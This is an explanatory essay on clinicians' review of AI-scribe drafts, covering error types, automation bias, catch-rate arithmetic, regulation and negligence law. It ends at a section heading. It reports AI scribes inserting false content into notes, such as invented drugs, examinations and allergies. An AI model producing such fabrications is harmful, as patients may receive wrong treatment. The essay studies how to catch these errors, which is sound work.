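# Checking that clinicians keep reviewing AI-drafted clinical notes carefully

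## How an AI-drafted note is produced, reviewed and signed

An AI scribe is software that records a medical visit, transcribes the conversation and drafts the clinical note, the written account of the visit that goes into the patient's record. A clinician (a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant) then reviews, corrects and signs the draft. The main attraction is less typing. Adoption has been quick. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 73% of US hospitals used the technology in 2025. Use by individual doctors is probably lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of physicians reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category that covers more than scribes.

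Drafts contain errors, and the clinician who was in the room is best placed to catch them before they enter the record. A health system can train staff at launch to review drafts carefully, but it is much harder to find out whether they still do so a year later, after thousands of mostly correct drafts.

### From the recording to the draft

In a hypothetical visit, a woman comes to a clinic with a bad cough and brings her husband. The doctor asks about allergies, and she says penicillin gives her a rash. Her husband mentions his own kidney transplant in passing. The doctor listens to her chest, says nothing about it, and prescribes an antibiotic.

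Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, divides what the software does with such a visit into three stages. The process begins with a microphone, usually in a phone, tablet or laptop, which turns the sound in the room into an electrical signal. The device measures that signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. The findings of the chest examination are already missing at this point, because the doctor never said them aloud. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) point out in *Beyond human ears* that the recording also misses anything the patient conveyed by pointing or looking frightened, which a human scribe in the room might have noticed.

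Speech recognition software then converts the numbers into a transcript. When several word sequences fit the same sound, the software picks one using the sound and statistical patterns in its training data. Related software groups the speech by voice and labels each voice as clinician, patient or someone else. Drug names are prone to transcription errors. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), a Dutch cardiology clinic reports that its scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". It turned nebivolol, a heart drug, into a sentence meaning roughly that the patient reports no fun.

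In the last stage, a language model turns the transcript into a draft note, using instructions about the format. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting likely next words. Developers optimize these models for plausible, coherent text, so the draft usually reads smoothly whether or not it is accurate.

Each stage works only from the output of the one before it and cannot check that output against what was said in the visit. Early mistakes can therefore reach the note, though many do not. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five scribe platforms in which about a fifth of the transcript errors reached the notes. The language model can also introduce its own errors, even when the transcript is perfect.

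### Review and signature

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who use a commercial AI scribe in their outpatient clinics. The software drafts text for four parts of the note: the history of the present illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan, which covers diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians choose which parts to insert, edit them in the electronic record and sign the note. Besides fixing mistakes, they cut wordy passages, restore words like "likely" where the draft stated something uncertain as fact, and add the detail that billing rules require.

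When the clinician signs the draft, it becomes their own account of the visit and enters the record. From then on the clinician is responsible for the content, as Kuhn notes, including any sentence the software wrote. The signature looks the same whether the clinician checked every line against memory or just scrolled to the bottom.

Many people who weren't at the visit then rely on the note. The next clinician to see the patient treats it as observed fact. Billing staff use it to determine the level of the visit. A neurosurgeon told Guo and colleagues that before approving an operation, an insurer may want to see that the patient has met several criteria, such as a certain number of weeks of physical therapy, so the history has to show them clearly. Other clinicians in the same interviews wrote their notes with a possible lawsuit in mind.

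Patients sometimes find errors in their notes that the clinician's review missed. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, includes multiple stories of errors that a patient noticed and a professional had not. In one, a patient who works in healthcare recognised a wrong diagnosis in the summary. The report's 44 stories cover all aspects of scribes and come from a survey that people chose to answer, so they can't be used to estimate how often reviews miss errors. They do show that some errors remain in signed notes, and an error that the patient also misses may stay in the record for years.

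### Four kinds of error

Most of the clearest examples come from *One note in three* by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who ran 142 test consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the notes with the transcripts. The consultations involved no real patients. The scribes also had no patient record to draw on, which makes some errors, such as an invented name, more likely than in a clinic where the record supplies such details.

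An omission leaves out something relevant from the visit. In one of these consultations, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. Several of the Irvine clinicians described adding negatives that the draft had left out, such as symptoms the patient had denied during the visit. A recorded negative is often the only evidence that the clinician considered a diagnosis and ruled it out.

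An unsupported statement, often called a hallucination, has no basis in the visit or the record. During one telephone consultation, a clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note contained a physical examination section describing the rash. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. Fox and colleagues point out that a later clinician who suspects a heart attack could wrongly withhold aspirin. A general practitioner writing in BJGP Life, an online magazine for the profession, found an instruction to "continue their Prozac" in a draft. Nobody had mentioned the drug and it was not in the transcript, so the error came from the drafting stage, not the speech recognition.

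Wrong details are harder to spot at a glance because the topic is still right. In the same set of test consultations, a clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave 500 mg up to four times daily, half the prescribed maximum. Losing a single word can do more damage. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, describes a patient in England who was told of demyelination, a form of nerve damage, after a scribe dropped the first word of "null demyelination". Although the scribe's error was an omission, it appears in the note as a false diagnosis, and whether anyone catches it depends on how it appears to the reader.

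Finally, the software can attribute words to the wrong person. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues of drafts that gave a spouse's transplant status to the patient, as in the imagined visit. The software can also record a clinician's question as something the patient reported. Having more people in the room seems to make errors more likely. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners in August 2025, scribe users reported errors most often in consultations with several people present.

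### Why an omission is harder to see

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation for why omissions are harder to catch than false statements. The clinician only has to recognise that a false sentence is wrong, but has to recall a missing detail unprompted and then notice that it is absent. If the draft for the woman with the cough reads "no known drug allergies", it contradicts what she said an hour ago, whereas a draft with no line about allergies reads as a complete and competent note.

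Delay makes this worse, because a clinician who reviews at the end of a session has to recall one visit from among several. The check depends on the clinician's memory of the visit, and they may also remember less when the scribe writes the note for them. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points to the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read.

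The claim that reviewers miss omissions more often than false sentences is inferred from how memory works. Biro and colleagues had trainee doctors look for errors in drafts of scripted visits. Omissions were the most common error for both products they tried, but they did not measure whether reviewers were more likely to miss omissions than false sentences. The argument is also weaker where the note has fixed headings, because a reader can notice an empty line marked "Allergies".

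### Three ways for attention to fail

Researchers who study how people work with machines have separate names for several kinds of failed checking, but writers on AI in medicine often treat them as the same.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. For example, a doctor might read "no known drug allergies" in a draft, vaguely remember something about penicillin, and decide that the software is right. AHRQ describes the tendency as strongest under time pressure or a heavy workload. AI drafting is meant to save time, but the quickest way to save it is to review the drafts less carefully.

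Automation complacency means monitoring a system poorly because it is usually right. A complacent doctor skims past the allergy line without checking it against anything, because it was correct in the last few hundred drafts. This differs from automation bias, in which the doctor looks at the error but defers to the software. A more accurate scribe can increase complacency because it gives users more reason to stop checking.

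Vigilance decrement is the decline, over minutes or hours, in a person's ability to detect rare events while watching for them continuously, as when someone monitors a radar screen through a long shift. A doctor who saves twenty drafts for the evening may catch a wrong dose in the third and miss a similar one in the eighteenth. AHRQ uses the term more loosely, for clinicians who grow less watchful over time because the AI rarely errs, but that is growing complacency. Rest or shorter review sessions should help with vigilance decrement, but would do little for a clinician who has come to trust the drafts over six months.

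Clinicians who review each note in a minute or two, straight after the visit, hardly monitor continuously for long enough for their attention to decline. They are more likely to have problems with complacency and bias.

### What a low error rate leaves open

Suppose that a share *e* of drafts contains one serious error, and that reviewers catch and correct a share *d* of those errors before signing. *d* is the catch rate. The share of signed notes that still contain a serious error, the residual error rate, is then

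residual error rate = *e*(1 − *d*)

provided that reviewers add no serious errors of their own. The trouble is that very different clinics can arrive at the same figure. Here are two invented ones, with 10,000 drafts each:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts with a serious error (*e*) | 5% | 1.25% |
| Catch rate (*d*) | 80% | 20% |
| Drafts with a serious error | 500 | 125 |
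| Errors caught before signing | 400 | 25 |
| Errors left in signed notes | 100 | 100 |
| Residual error rate | 1% | 1% |

A low error rate in signed notes does not show that clinicians are reading the drafts carefully. An auditor who looks only at signed notes will find a 1% error rate in both clinics, although the rate is low in clinic A because clinicians read the drafts and in clinic B because the scribe makes few errors. Four out of five serious errors in clinic B's drafts remain in the signed notes.

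Patients in the two clinics are equally safe only while *e* stays the same. If a software update, a new specialty or a noisier room raises the error rate of clinic B's drafts to 5%, and its reviewers work as they did before, its residual error rate rises to 4%, compared with 1% at clinic A, whose drafts already have a 5% error rate.

The two columns could also describe one clinic at two dates. Suppose the vendor improves the scribe, serious errors in drafts fall by three quarters, and the clinicians understandably review less carefully, so their catch rate drops from 80% to 20%. The residual error rate would stay at 1%, and a chart of it would not show the decline in review. This scenario is plausible because complacency would lower the catch rate as drafts improve.

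Rearranging the formula gives *d* = 1 − residual/*e*, so calculating the catch rate requires knowing both how often the signed notes are wrong and how often the drafts were wrong before anyone edited them.

Even then, *d* averages over different kinds of error. Suppose half the serious errors in drafts are omissions and half are false sentences, and reviewers catch 20% of the omissions and 80% of the false sentences. The overall catch rate is 50%. If an update then eliminates the false sentences but not the omissions, the catch rate falls to 20%, even though clinicians are reading as carefully as before. A falling catch rate is evidence of fading attention only when the mix of errors has stayed roughly the same, or when the auditor counts each kind separately.

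## Three views of what makes a signed note safe

Few people dispute that AI scribes make errors or that a clinician should review the drafts, but they disagree about how to keep catching those errors once the tool is routine. On the clinician view, the person who signs the note is the safeguard, because they were present at the visit and are accountable for the note. On the measurement view, requiring review does little unless the organisation checks whether it happens. On the redesign view, busy clinicians cannot carefully review every draft, so health systems should change the task or give part of it to software.

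### The clinician as the safeguard

*Response to Sun and Colleagues* (Armitage, 2025) defends the clinician view. Sun and colleagues had proposed telling patients about AI-drafted documents, keeping the transcripts for a period so that someone could check the summaries, and settling who is liable for harm. Armitage replies that most of these protections are unnecessary when the software only summarises, because the clinician who conducted the visit reviews, edits and approves the text. They can restore the main point of the visit if the draft obscures it, and soften the wording if it turns a possibility into a certainty. They are accountable for the result in the same way as for a note they typed.

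The argument rests partly on what only the doctor knows. A second reader with the transcript could spot a wrong dose, but not a missing examination finding that the doctor never spoke aloud. It also rests on accountability, because one named person has to answer for the note. If a vendor, a hospital and a doctor share the job of checking, each may assume the others are doing it. The arrangement is also familiar, since clinicians have signed dictated notes and corrected typists' letters for decades.

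I think the argument shows that clinicians can correct the draft, but patients need them to actually do it, and Armitage gives no estimate of how often they do. He also holds that any bias in a summary must come from the conversation or notes it summarises. That seems to understate the software's role, since AI scribes have inserted drugs and examinations that nobody mentioned.

He argues that nobody keeps a transcript behind a typed note, so a reviewed AI note should not need one either. Deleting transcripts would save money and reduce the privacy risk, but an auditor would need the transcript or recording to find out whether review works. *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold* (2025), a summary of a New England Journal of Medicine article by the patient group IPCSG, reports that most US institutions already delete the transcript once the clinician has finalised the note.

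### What official guidance requires

Regulators mostly take the clinician view, at least in their wording. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, read 74 English-language documents from regulators, government bodies and health services. Only 13 deal directly with scribes, all of them from the UK, Canada or Australia. The other 61 cover related subjects such as medical devices and privacy.

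Atiku uses the term "drafting fiction" for a convention found throughout these documents, in which AI text counts as provisional until a clinician approves it and then becomes a professional record. Like a legal fiction, the convention settles who is responsible, and Atiku does not use the term to accuse anyone of deceit. Hospitals can use the convention to reassure patients that a professional checks every note, and regulators can use it to hold that professional to account. Whether the note is safer depends on what the clinician does before approving it.

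The Australian documents describe the clinician's duty as one of authorship. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health tells clinicians to confirm that information is "true, accurate, and complete". In its *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care leaves responsibility for the summary with the clinician. Atiku reports that the commission also warns, in unusually concrete terms, that a scribe may invent a diagnosis, add or drop a treatment step, or write "mediation" for "medication". In the companion *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025), the commission concedes that evidence of safety may lag behind adoption.

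Canadian bodies focus more on what enters the record. Ontario's privacy commissioner wants clinicians to review AI-generated text before it enters the electronic record, and wants software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure. Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" generated content before it enters the record. The province's health organisation, Shared Health, also wants a label on the note naming the scribe that generated it. Controls like these can keep unsigned drafts out of the record, but they cannot show whether a clinician reviewed a note carefully before signing it.

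NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve outputs before anyone acts on them, and it names automation bias as a risk. Beyond review, it asks organisations to audit clinical documentation continually and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. In a July 2026 letter to health service leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England and the devices regulator ask boards to assure themselves that users remain responsible for reviewing the output. They also ask boards to secure contracts that let them audit compliance and deal with new risks when the vendor updates the model.

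Almost nobody defines the review itself. Atiku found few documents that state how long it should take or how a clinic should protect the time. The duty to verify also doesn't specify whether the clinician should compare the draft with memory, the transcript or the recording. A doctor who reads a note for five seconds and one who reads it for five minutes could both claim to have reviewed it. The documents are similarly vague about which errors to count and how much deterioration should trigger action. NHS England's audits could help, but an audit of signed notes alone would have missed the difference between the two invented clinics with the same 1% error rate.

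This vagueness matters more because the software changes. Testers in South West England found errors in summaries from every product they tried, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their algorithms. A clinician who has learned which mistakes to look for may be looking for the wrong ones after an update.

Atiku coded the documents alone and left out guidance from medical colleges and doctors' associations, which advise their members but do not regulate them. Some of those bodies may define review more tightly. Still, the finding is that instructions are missing from documents anyone can check, and it fits the wording of the NHS guidance.

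British device regulation also assumes that a clinician reviews the note. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, decided that a scribe intended only to transcribe or summarise a visit is not a medical device. Its examples of such products all have a clinician reviewing the output. A product that saves transcripts without review, works out which tests the patient needs and orders them by itself does count as a device. The legal test is the maker's intended purpose, so the maker of an ordinary scribe does not have to show that reviewers catch its errors. The MHRA's decision replaced an earlier NHS position, recorded by Atiku, that summarising products were likely to be devices.

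The decision removes some outside checks. Makers of medical devices must watch for problems after launch and report serious incidents to the regulator. When a scribe isn't classed as a medical device, more depends on the buyer, although NHS clinical safety standards still apply to all digital products. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that responsibility for inaccurate notes will fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. In *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates complained to The BMJ that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. That complaint conflates checking a note with assessing a product. A doctor can notice that a note misreports the allergy they asked about without understanding audio compression, but would need outside help to know that a product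 drops one allergy in fifty.

The United States has even less regulation specific to AI scribes. According to IPCSG, they do not need oversight by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI in Healthcare*, a set of slides for state legislators, describes a patchwork of binding and non-binding policy on medical AI and recommends specific requirements for human review. Where no such requirement exists, the safeguard depends on the hospital's policy and the clinician's professional duty.

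### Who is liable for a signed error

Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the penicillin rash signs a draft that reads "no known drug allergies". A colleague relies on it and prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The patient has a severe reaction and sues in England.

There is little case law, but NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, expects courts to apply the ordinary tests. Under the *Bolam* test, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support what they did. Under *Bolitho*, that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on how existing law applies to AI. The law firm Clyde & Co explains in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that a professional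 risks a finding of negligence if they fail to oversee an AI system's output properly or do not understand the tool well enough to use it with care.

*Bolam* is hard to apply to a new habit such as skimming AI drafts. If most doctors come to skim them, a defendant may find respectable colleagues who would have skimmed the draft in question too. The dispute would then be about whether skimming is defensible, which depends on how many errors it misses. A court would therefore need to know the catch rate, just as the health system does.

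The patient must also show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. This is easier to show if the colleague read the allergy line and prescribed straight away. If the colleague asked her about allergies again and misheard the answer, the false note may have made no difference.

If the patient wins, the doctor probably won't pay the damages. An NHS trust is liable for its employees' negligence. It also owes patients a non-delegable duty of care, which it cannot escape by handing the work to someone else. Clyde & Co conclude that a trust probably could not defend itself by blaming a defective tool. It could try to recover the money from the developer through its contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. NHS Resolution thinks claims are far more likely against the treating organisation than against the developer.

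If the court decides that the doctor acted reasonably, her negligence claim against the doctor fails, and she may have to turn to the company that made the scribe. But the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products, is hard to apply to software that isn't part of a physical product. The Law Commission plans to consult on changing the Act's definition of a product.

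Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, wants that gap closed. In *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), it warns that clinicians could be exposed to liability when AI influences their decisions. New Law Journal, in *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, notes that the concern is strongest for systems that suggest diagnoses and treatments. I think the concern is weaker for scribes. A doctor who follows a wrong AI reading of a scan may have had no way to tell it was wrong, but the doctor in this example heard the patient say "penicillin". That doctor had better evidence than the software, so it is harder to argue that relying on the draft was reasonable.

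### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

That difference supports an economic argument for the clinician view. Legal scholars often argue that liability should fall on whoever can avoid a harm at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. For a single wrong allergy line, that party seems to be the clinician, who already knows the right answer, has the draft open, and can correct it in a few seconds. The hospital would have to pay somebody to listen to the visit, and the vendor may have no way of knowing that its software misheard.

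Clinicians don't know in advance which drafts contain errors, so what matters is the time it takes to check all of them. Suppose that in the two invented clinics, with 10,000 drafts each, careful review takes one minute longer per draft than a skim and catches 80% of serious errors, while a skim catches none. Careful review then takes each clinic an extra 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. In clinic A, where 500 drafts contain a serious error, it catches 400 of them, which is 25 extra minutes per error caught. In clinic B, where only 125 drafts do, it catches 100, which is 100 extra minutes per error caught.

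A minute of checking might well be worth it in both places, since a missed allergy can kill someone. But the clinician's advantage shrinks as the scribe improves, and it is smallest for recurring mistakes. If a scribe regularly drops the first word of phrases like "null demyelination", one change by the vendor could prevent the error in every clinic using the product, whereas thousands of clinicians would each have to keep catching it. So I expect the most efficient arrangement to make vendors responsible for repeated patterns and clinicians for errors that only they can recognise.

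The argument also depends on liability changing behaviour at the moment of signing. A doctor running late saves a minute now by not proofreading, while harm from a missed error is rare, may surface years later, and in the NHS will usually cost the trust rather than the doctor. Professional discipline affects the doctor more personally, but it is also remote. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* quotes clinicians from an online discussion. One insisted on always proofreading, because a hallucination becomes your responsibility once you sign. Another observed that "proofreading is disincentivized in any model which rewards productivity". The comments are self-selected, so they can't show how common either attitude is, but the second describes a conflict that reminding clinicians of their responsibility would not remove.

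### Why a duty might need measuring

People who hold the measurement view usually accept that the clinician should be responsible, but they object when organisations treat the assignment of responsibility as evidence that the work gets done. Lee, an emergency physician and health IT consultant, makes this point in *AI in Clinical Practice*, a set of slides for an April 2026 workshop at the US National Academies. Under the heading "Reality vs. Theater", he contrasts the official safeguard of a human in the loop with a physician who reviews for five seconds while managing five other things. He thinks policymakers should ask whether there was a system to detect when the AI was failing.

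Lee gives the five-second figure as an illustration, without measurements. His argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because a manager who sees 10,000 signatures and no complaints still cannot tell whether anyone read the drafts properly.

Lee also argues that an error does more harm once it is in the record. It can spread from the signed note to the problem list, disease registries and the hospital's analytics. The next AI system to summarise the patient's history may then treat the error as established fact. He calls this "laundered history". A later clinician who sees the same false statement in three places may take the repetition as confirmation, even though all three copies came from one bad draft.

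At the workshop where Lee spoke, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described an error from her own practice. She and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Yazdany directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, where her team tracks use of the tools, automation bias, and changes in clinicians' editing over time. Medical Economics (2026) mentions a simpler approach at UC Davis, which tracked the percentage of notes that clinicians edited and treated it as a warning sign when a doctor stopped editing.

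There is also a legal reason to measure. The organisation usually pays for the error, and it sets the length of appointments and chooses the software. NHS Resolution advises NHS bodies to keep audit trails of how staff considered AI outputs, and Clyde & Co tell defendants to preserve evidence about the degree of human oversight. But such evidence could also hurt the defence, because a trust that found a catch rate of 20% and did nothing would look worse in court than one that had never measured it. Hospitals worried about liability therefore have a reason not to measure, which seems to me a good argument for regulators to require some measurement.

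Measurement can also give only the appearance of safety. Lee's list of failed safeguards includes dashboards that nobody has the staff to act on. Jodyn Platt, a health policy researcher who also presented at the workshop, quoted the warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a hospital rewards doctors for editing, they can change a comma in each note. If it times how long the draft stays open, they can leave it on the screen without reading it. Under the measurement view, a hospital therefore needs an indicator that doctors can't easily satisfy without finding errors, and someone with the authority to respond when it falls.

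### Whether review asks too much

The redesign view starts from the work that review involves. Joshua Ohde, Lauren Rost, Joshua Overgaard and their colleagues at the Mayo Clinic gave an early version in *The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content*, a perspective in NEJM AI. According to OncoDaily, they challenge the idea that keeping a human in the loop is a sufficient safeguard. They say AI drafting gives clinicians a new mental burden and shifts accountability onto them. They call for developers and health systems to collaborate on assurance, for more usable tools, and for models of shared responsibility.

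Clinicians who write a note from scratch decide what matters as they write, but those reviewing an AI draft must check the draft's selection against their memory. Together, Atiku's documents call for the reviewer to detect misheard words, missing treatment steps, invented content and misread context, while also guarding against their own overreliance. The phrase "review for accuracy" understates how much this is to do between patients.

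Reading every note once would take a clinician who sees 20 patients a day roughly 80 minutes. Yazdany reported that the average progress note grew about 5% with scribes, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters. At six characters per word, counting the space, the longer note has about 1,000 words, which an adult reading 240 words a minute would finish in about four minutes. The 80-minute estimate overstates the burden, because progress notes often include lists and copied text that the scribe did not write and the clinician already knows. But even 40 minutes a day would use up much of the time that many clinicians hope a scribe will save them.

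A polished draft also makes careful review harder. *Clinician as editor* (2024), an essay in The Lancet, predicted that notes that already look complete "will be hard to resist".

Residents under time pressure seem to have had this difficulty with AI-drafted hospital summaries. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that these summaries kept slightly more false statements after editing than summaries that began with a physician's draft, though most of those statements were minor.

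Proposals for redesign range from modest to drastic. A clinic can protect time for review, as Atiku recommends, or choose software with a better review screen. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) argues that a draft's layout and visual cues affect whether clinicians find errors, even when the underlying model is good. It adds that few vendors provide systematic evidence of how clinicians detect errors when using their software. This admission is more credible because the authors' affiliations include Suki, a scribe vendor.

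Another option is to let the scribe draft less. Yazdany does not use it for the assessment and plan, because writing that part is how she thinks a case through. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* makes the most drastic proposal: it suggests that the physician write the note and the language model review it. The clinician would then recall the visit before seeing the software's version of it. But this gives up much of the saved typing, which is why most clinics bought a scribe.

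Sharing the checking with software preserves the time saved by AI drafting. Software doesn't tire, so it can compare every line of the note with the transcript even at the end of a long day. It would still miss a finding that nobody spoke aloud, and it could repeat a speech-recognition error already in the transcript. Defenders of the clinician view also worry that a doctor who knows a program has checked the note has one more reason to skim it.

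### Where the views are compatible

A health system can hold the signing clinician responsible, measure how many errors they catch, and redesign the task at the same time. English law already leans towards this combined approach, because the clinician and the trust both owe a duty of care. In September 2026, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended sharing responsibility across the health system, as HTN reported in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The government has not yet responded.

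The three views lead to different decisions when hospitals have to make trade-offs. If an audit finds that doctors are missing half the serious errors, a manager who holds the clinician view will remind or retrain them, while a manager who holds the redesign view will shorten the drafts or lengthen the appointments. If the budget covers either an audit team or a software checker, a manager who holds the measurement view will choose the audit team. The views also conflict over recordings, because Armitage would let hospitals delete them and a paired audit requires them.

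Much of this disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

1. **How many serious errors do clinicians catch in ordinary work?** The clinician view needs a high catch rate for omissions as well as for false statements. If attentive clinicians with enough time still miss most errors, responsibility alone can't be the safeguard. A high rate among busy clinicians would remove much of the case for redesign.

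2. **Does the catch rate fall over months of use?** If it holds steady, a good test at launch and another after each major update might be enough. The case for continuous measurement is much stronger if checking fades while the software stays the same.

3. **Can routine records show whether someone is checking?** Edit shares and review times are cheap to collect. If they don't track the catch rate, an organisation will need paired audits or planted errors, which cost more and raise questions of privacy and safety.

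4. **Do clinicians catch more errors after someone shows them what they missed?** The measurement view depends heavily on this, since a number that changes nothing protects nobody. If feedback fails even with willing clinicians, the task itself is the more likely problem.

5. **Does careful review leave any time saved?** A clinic that must choose between thorough checking and the efficiency it paid for will be under constant pressure to give up the checking.

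6. **Can software find the serious errors that clinicians miss, without making clinicians less careful?** What matters is the catch rate of the two together. A checker that finds 60% of errors would leave patients worse off if clinicians who used to catch 70% stopped looking.

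## How many errors clinicians catch in AI drafts

To measure directly how many errors clinicians catch, researchers would need drafts from real visits, a list of the errors in each one, and a record of which errors the clinician corrected before signing. The clinician who saw the patient would have to do the review, at normal working speed. Very little published research comes close. *From authoring to editing*, an October 2026 paper on trainee doctors who use AI scribes, points out that human review works only if the reviewer is competent and the review happens. It concludes that the published evidence "speaks to neither".

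Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as signing dictated notes, editing hospital summaries and diagnosing with a chatbot's help. Some of these are easier than checking an AI scribe's draft and some are harder.

### Dictated notes before AI scribes

The fullest count of errors before and after signature comes from a study of an older technology, speech recognition. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, examined 217 notes that 144 physicians at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript from the audio and counted the differences between it and the note at each stage. Two practising physicians then decided which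 errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

| Stage | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 468 | 138 of 217 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 32 of 217 (14.7%) |
| After the physician signed | 21 | 17 of 217 (7.8%) |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribe research written for dentists, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as a benefit of human review. That is fair, but the transcriptionists removed 427 of the 468 significant errors (91%), while the physicians removed 20 of the 41 that remained (49%).

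An AI scribe usually sends its draft straight to the clinician, so the 49% is the more relevant figure. It may understate the share of errors clinicians would catch, because a professional had already missed those 41 errors and they were presumably harder to spot than most. On the other hand, a physician reviewing the raw software output would have faced eleven times as many significant errors. The counts are also net, so a physician who fixed one error and introduced another would appear to have fixed none.

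Some of the errors left in signed notes were easy to see. When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they leave a row of question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. We can't calculate a catch rate from this because we don't know how many blanks physicians did fill in, but it seems unlikely that anyone who read those sixteen notes would have left the marks there. In another case, the doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

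The physicians seem to have put more effort into errors that mattered. Their review cut all errors by 29%, from 461 to 328, but significant errors by 49%. The gap was widest in discharge summaries, where they removed only 16% of all errors but cut significant ones from 13 to 6. A doctor who doesn't change "in" to "under" may still be reading for meaning, so a catch rate that counts every error equally would make reviewers look worse than they are.

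AI drafts are probably harder to check than dictated notes, for two reasons. Physicians who dictate have composed the note themselves, so they know what it should contain. Speech recognition errors also tend to look odd on the page, like "grown mass" for "groin mass" in one signed note, while a language model's errors usually appear in sensible sentences.

### Three minutes with a hospital summary

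Researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, tested editing under time pressure. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* covers 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, with an average stay of just under six days. Each admission had two summaries, one written by the patient's own physicians and one drafted by a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

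Ten residents (doctors in specialty training) edited the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. On average they changed 31.5% of the AI drafts and 44.8% of the physicians' drafts. Eight senior hospital doctors, who also didn't know the source, then compared the edited versions in pairs.

The versions that began with AI did better on completeness but slightly worse on false statements. Of 200 comparisons, 129 showed no difference in false statements, 52 favoured the version that began with a physician (43 of them only slightly), and 19 favoured the one that began with AI.

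The study does not show whether the residents read the AI drafts less carefully. They changed less in the AI drafts than in the physicians' drafts and left more false statements behind, but the study did not count the false statements before editing, so it gives no catch rate. Worse AI drafts would produce the same pattern. Suppose the AI drafts contained four false statements each and the physicians' drafts two. Residents who removed half from each would leave two in the AI drafts and one in the physicians' drafts, despite reading both equally well. If both kinds of draft had started with two, the same result would mean that the residents removed half from the physicians' drafts and none from the AI drafts.

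Some evidence supports the first explanation. The models could not process the record of a whole hospital stay at once, so the tool summarised individual notes, combined those into daily summaries, and drafted from the result. The researchers say this often put events in the wrong order, and the senior doctors blamed many of the false statements on sequence errors and awkward language. Newer models can read more text at once and no longer need the workaround. A resident who never treated the patient and has had ten minutes with the record would also find it hard to notice that events are in the wrong order.

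Residents may have edited the AI drafts less because those drafts were more complete, not because they checked them less carefully. They deleted about the same amount from each kind of draft, 396 characters from the AI's and 422 from the physicians'. Most of the difference was in how much they added, which averaged 197 characters for the AI drafts and 359 for the physicians'.

Less careful reading could still have played a part. The residents did not know which drafts came from software, so unless they guessed, they can't have trusted those drafts more for that reason. But the AI drafts were a quarter longer (282 words against 226), and the residents had the same three minutes for each draft. Readers may also be less suspicious of text that looks tidy and complete, whoever wrote it. The study can't separate these effects from the effect of draft quality.

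### One fabricated splint

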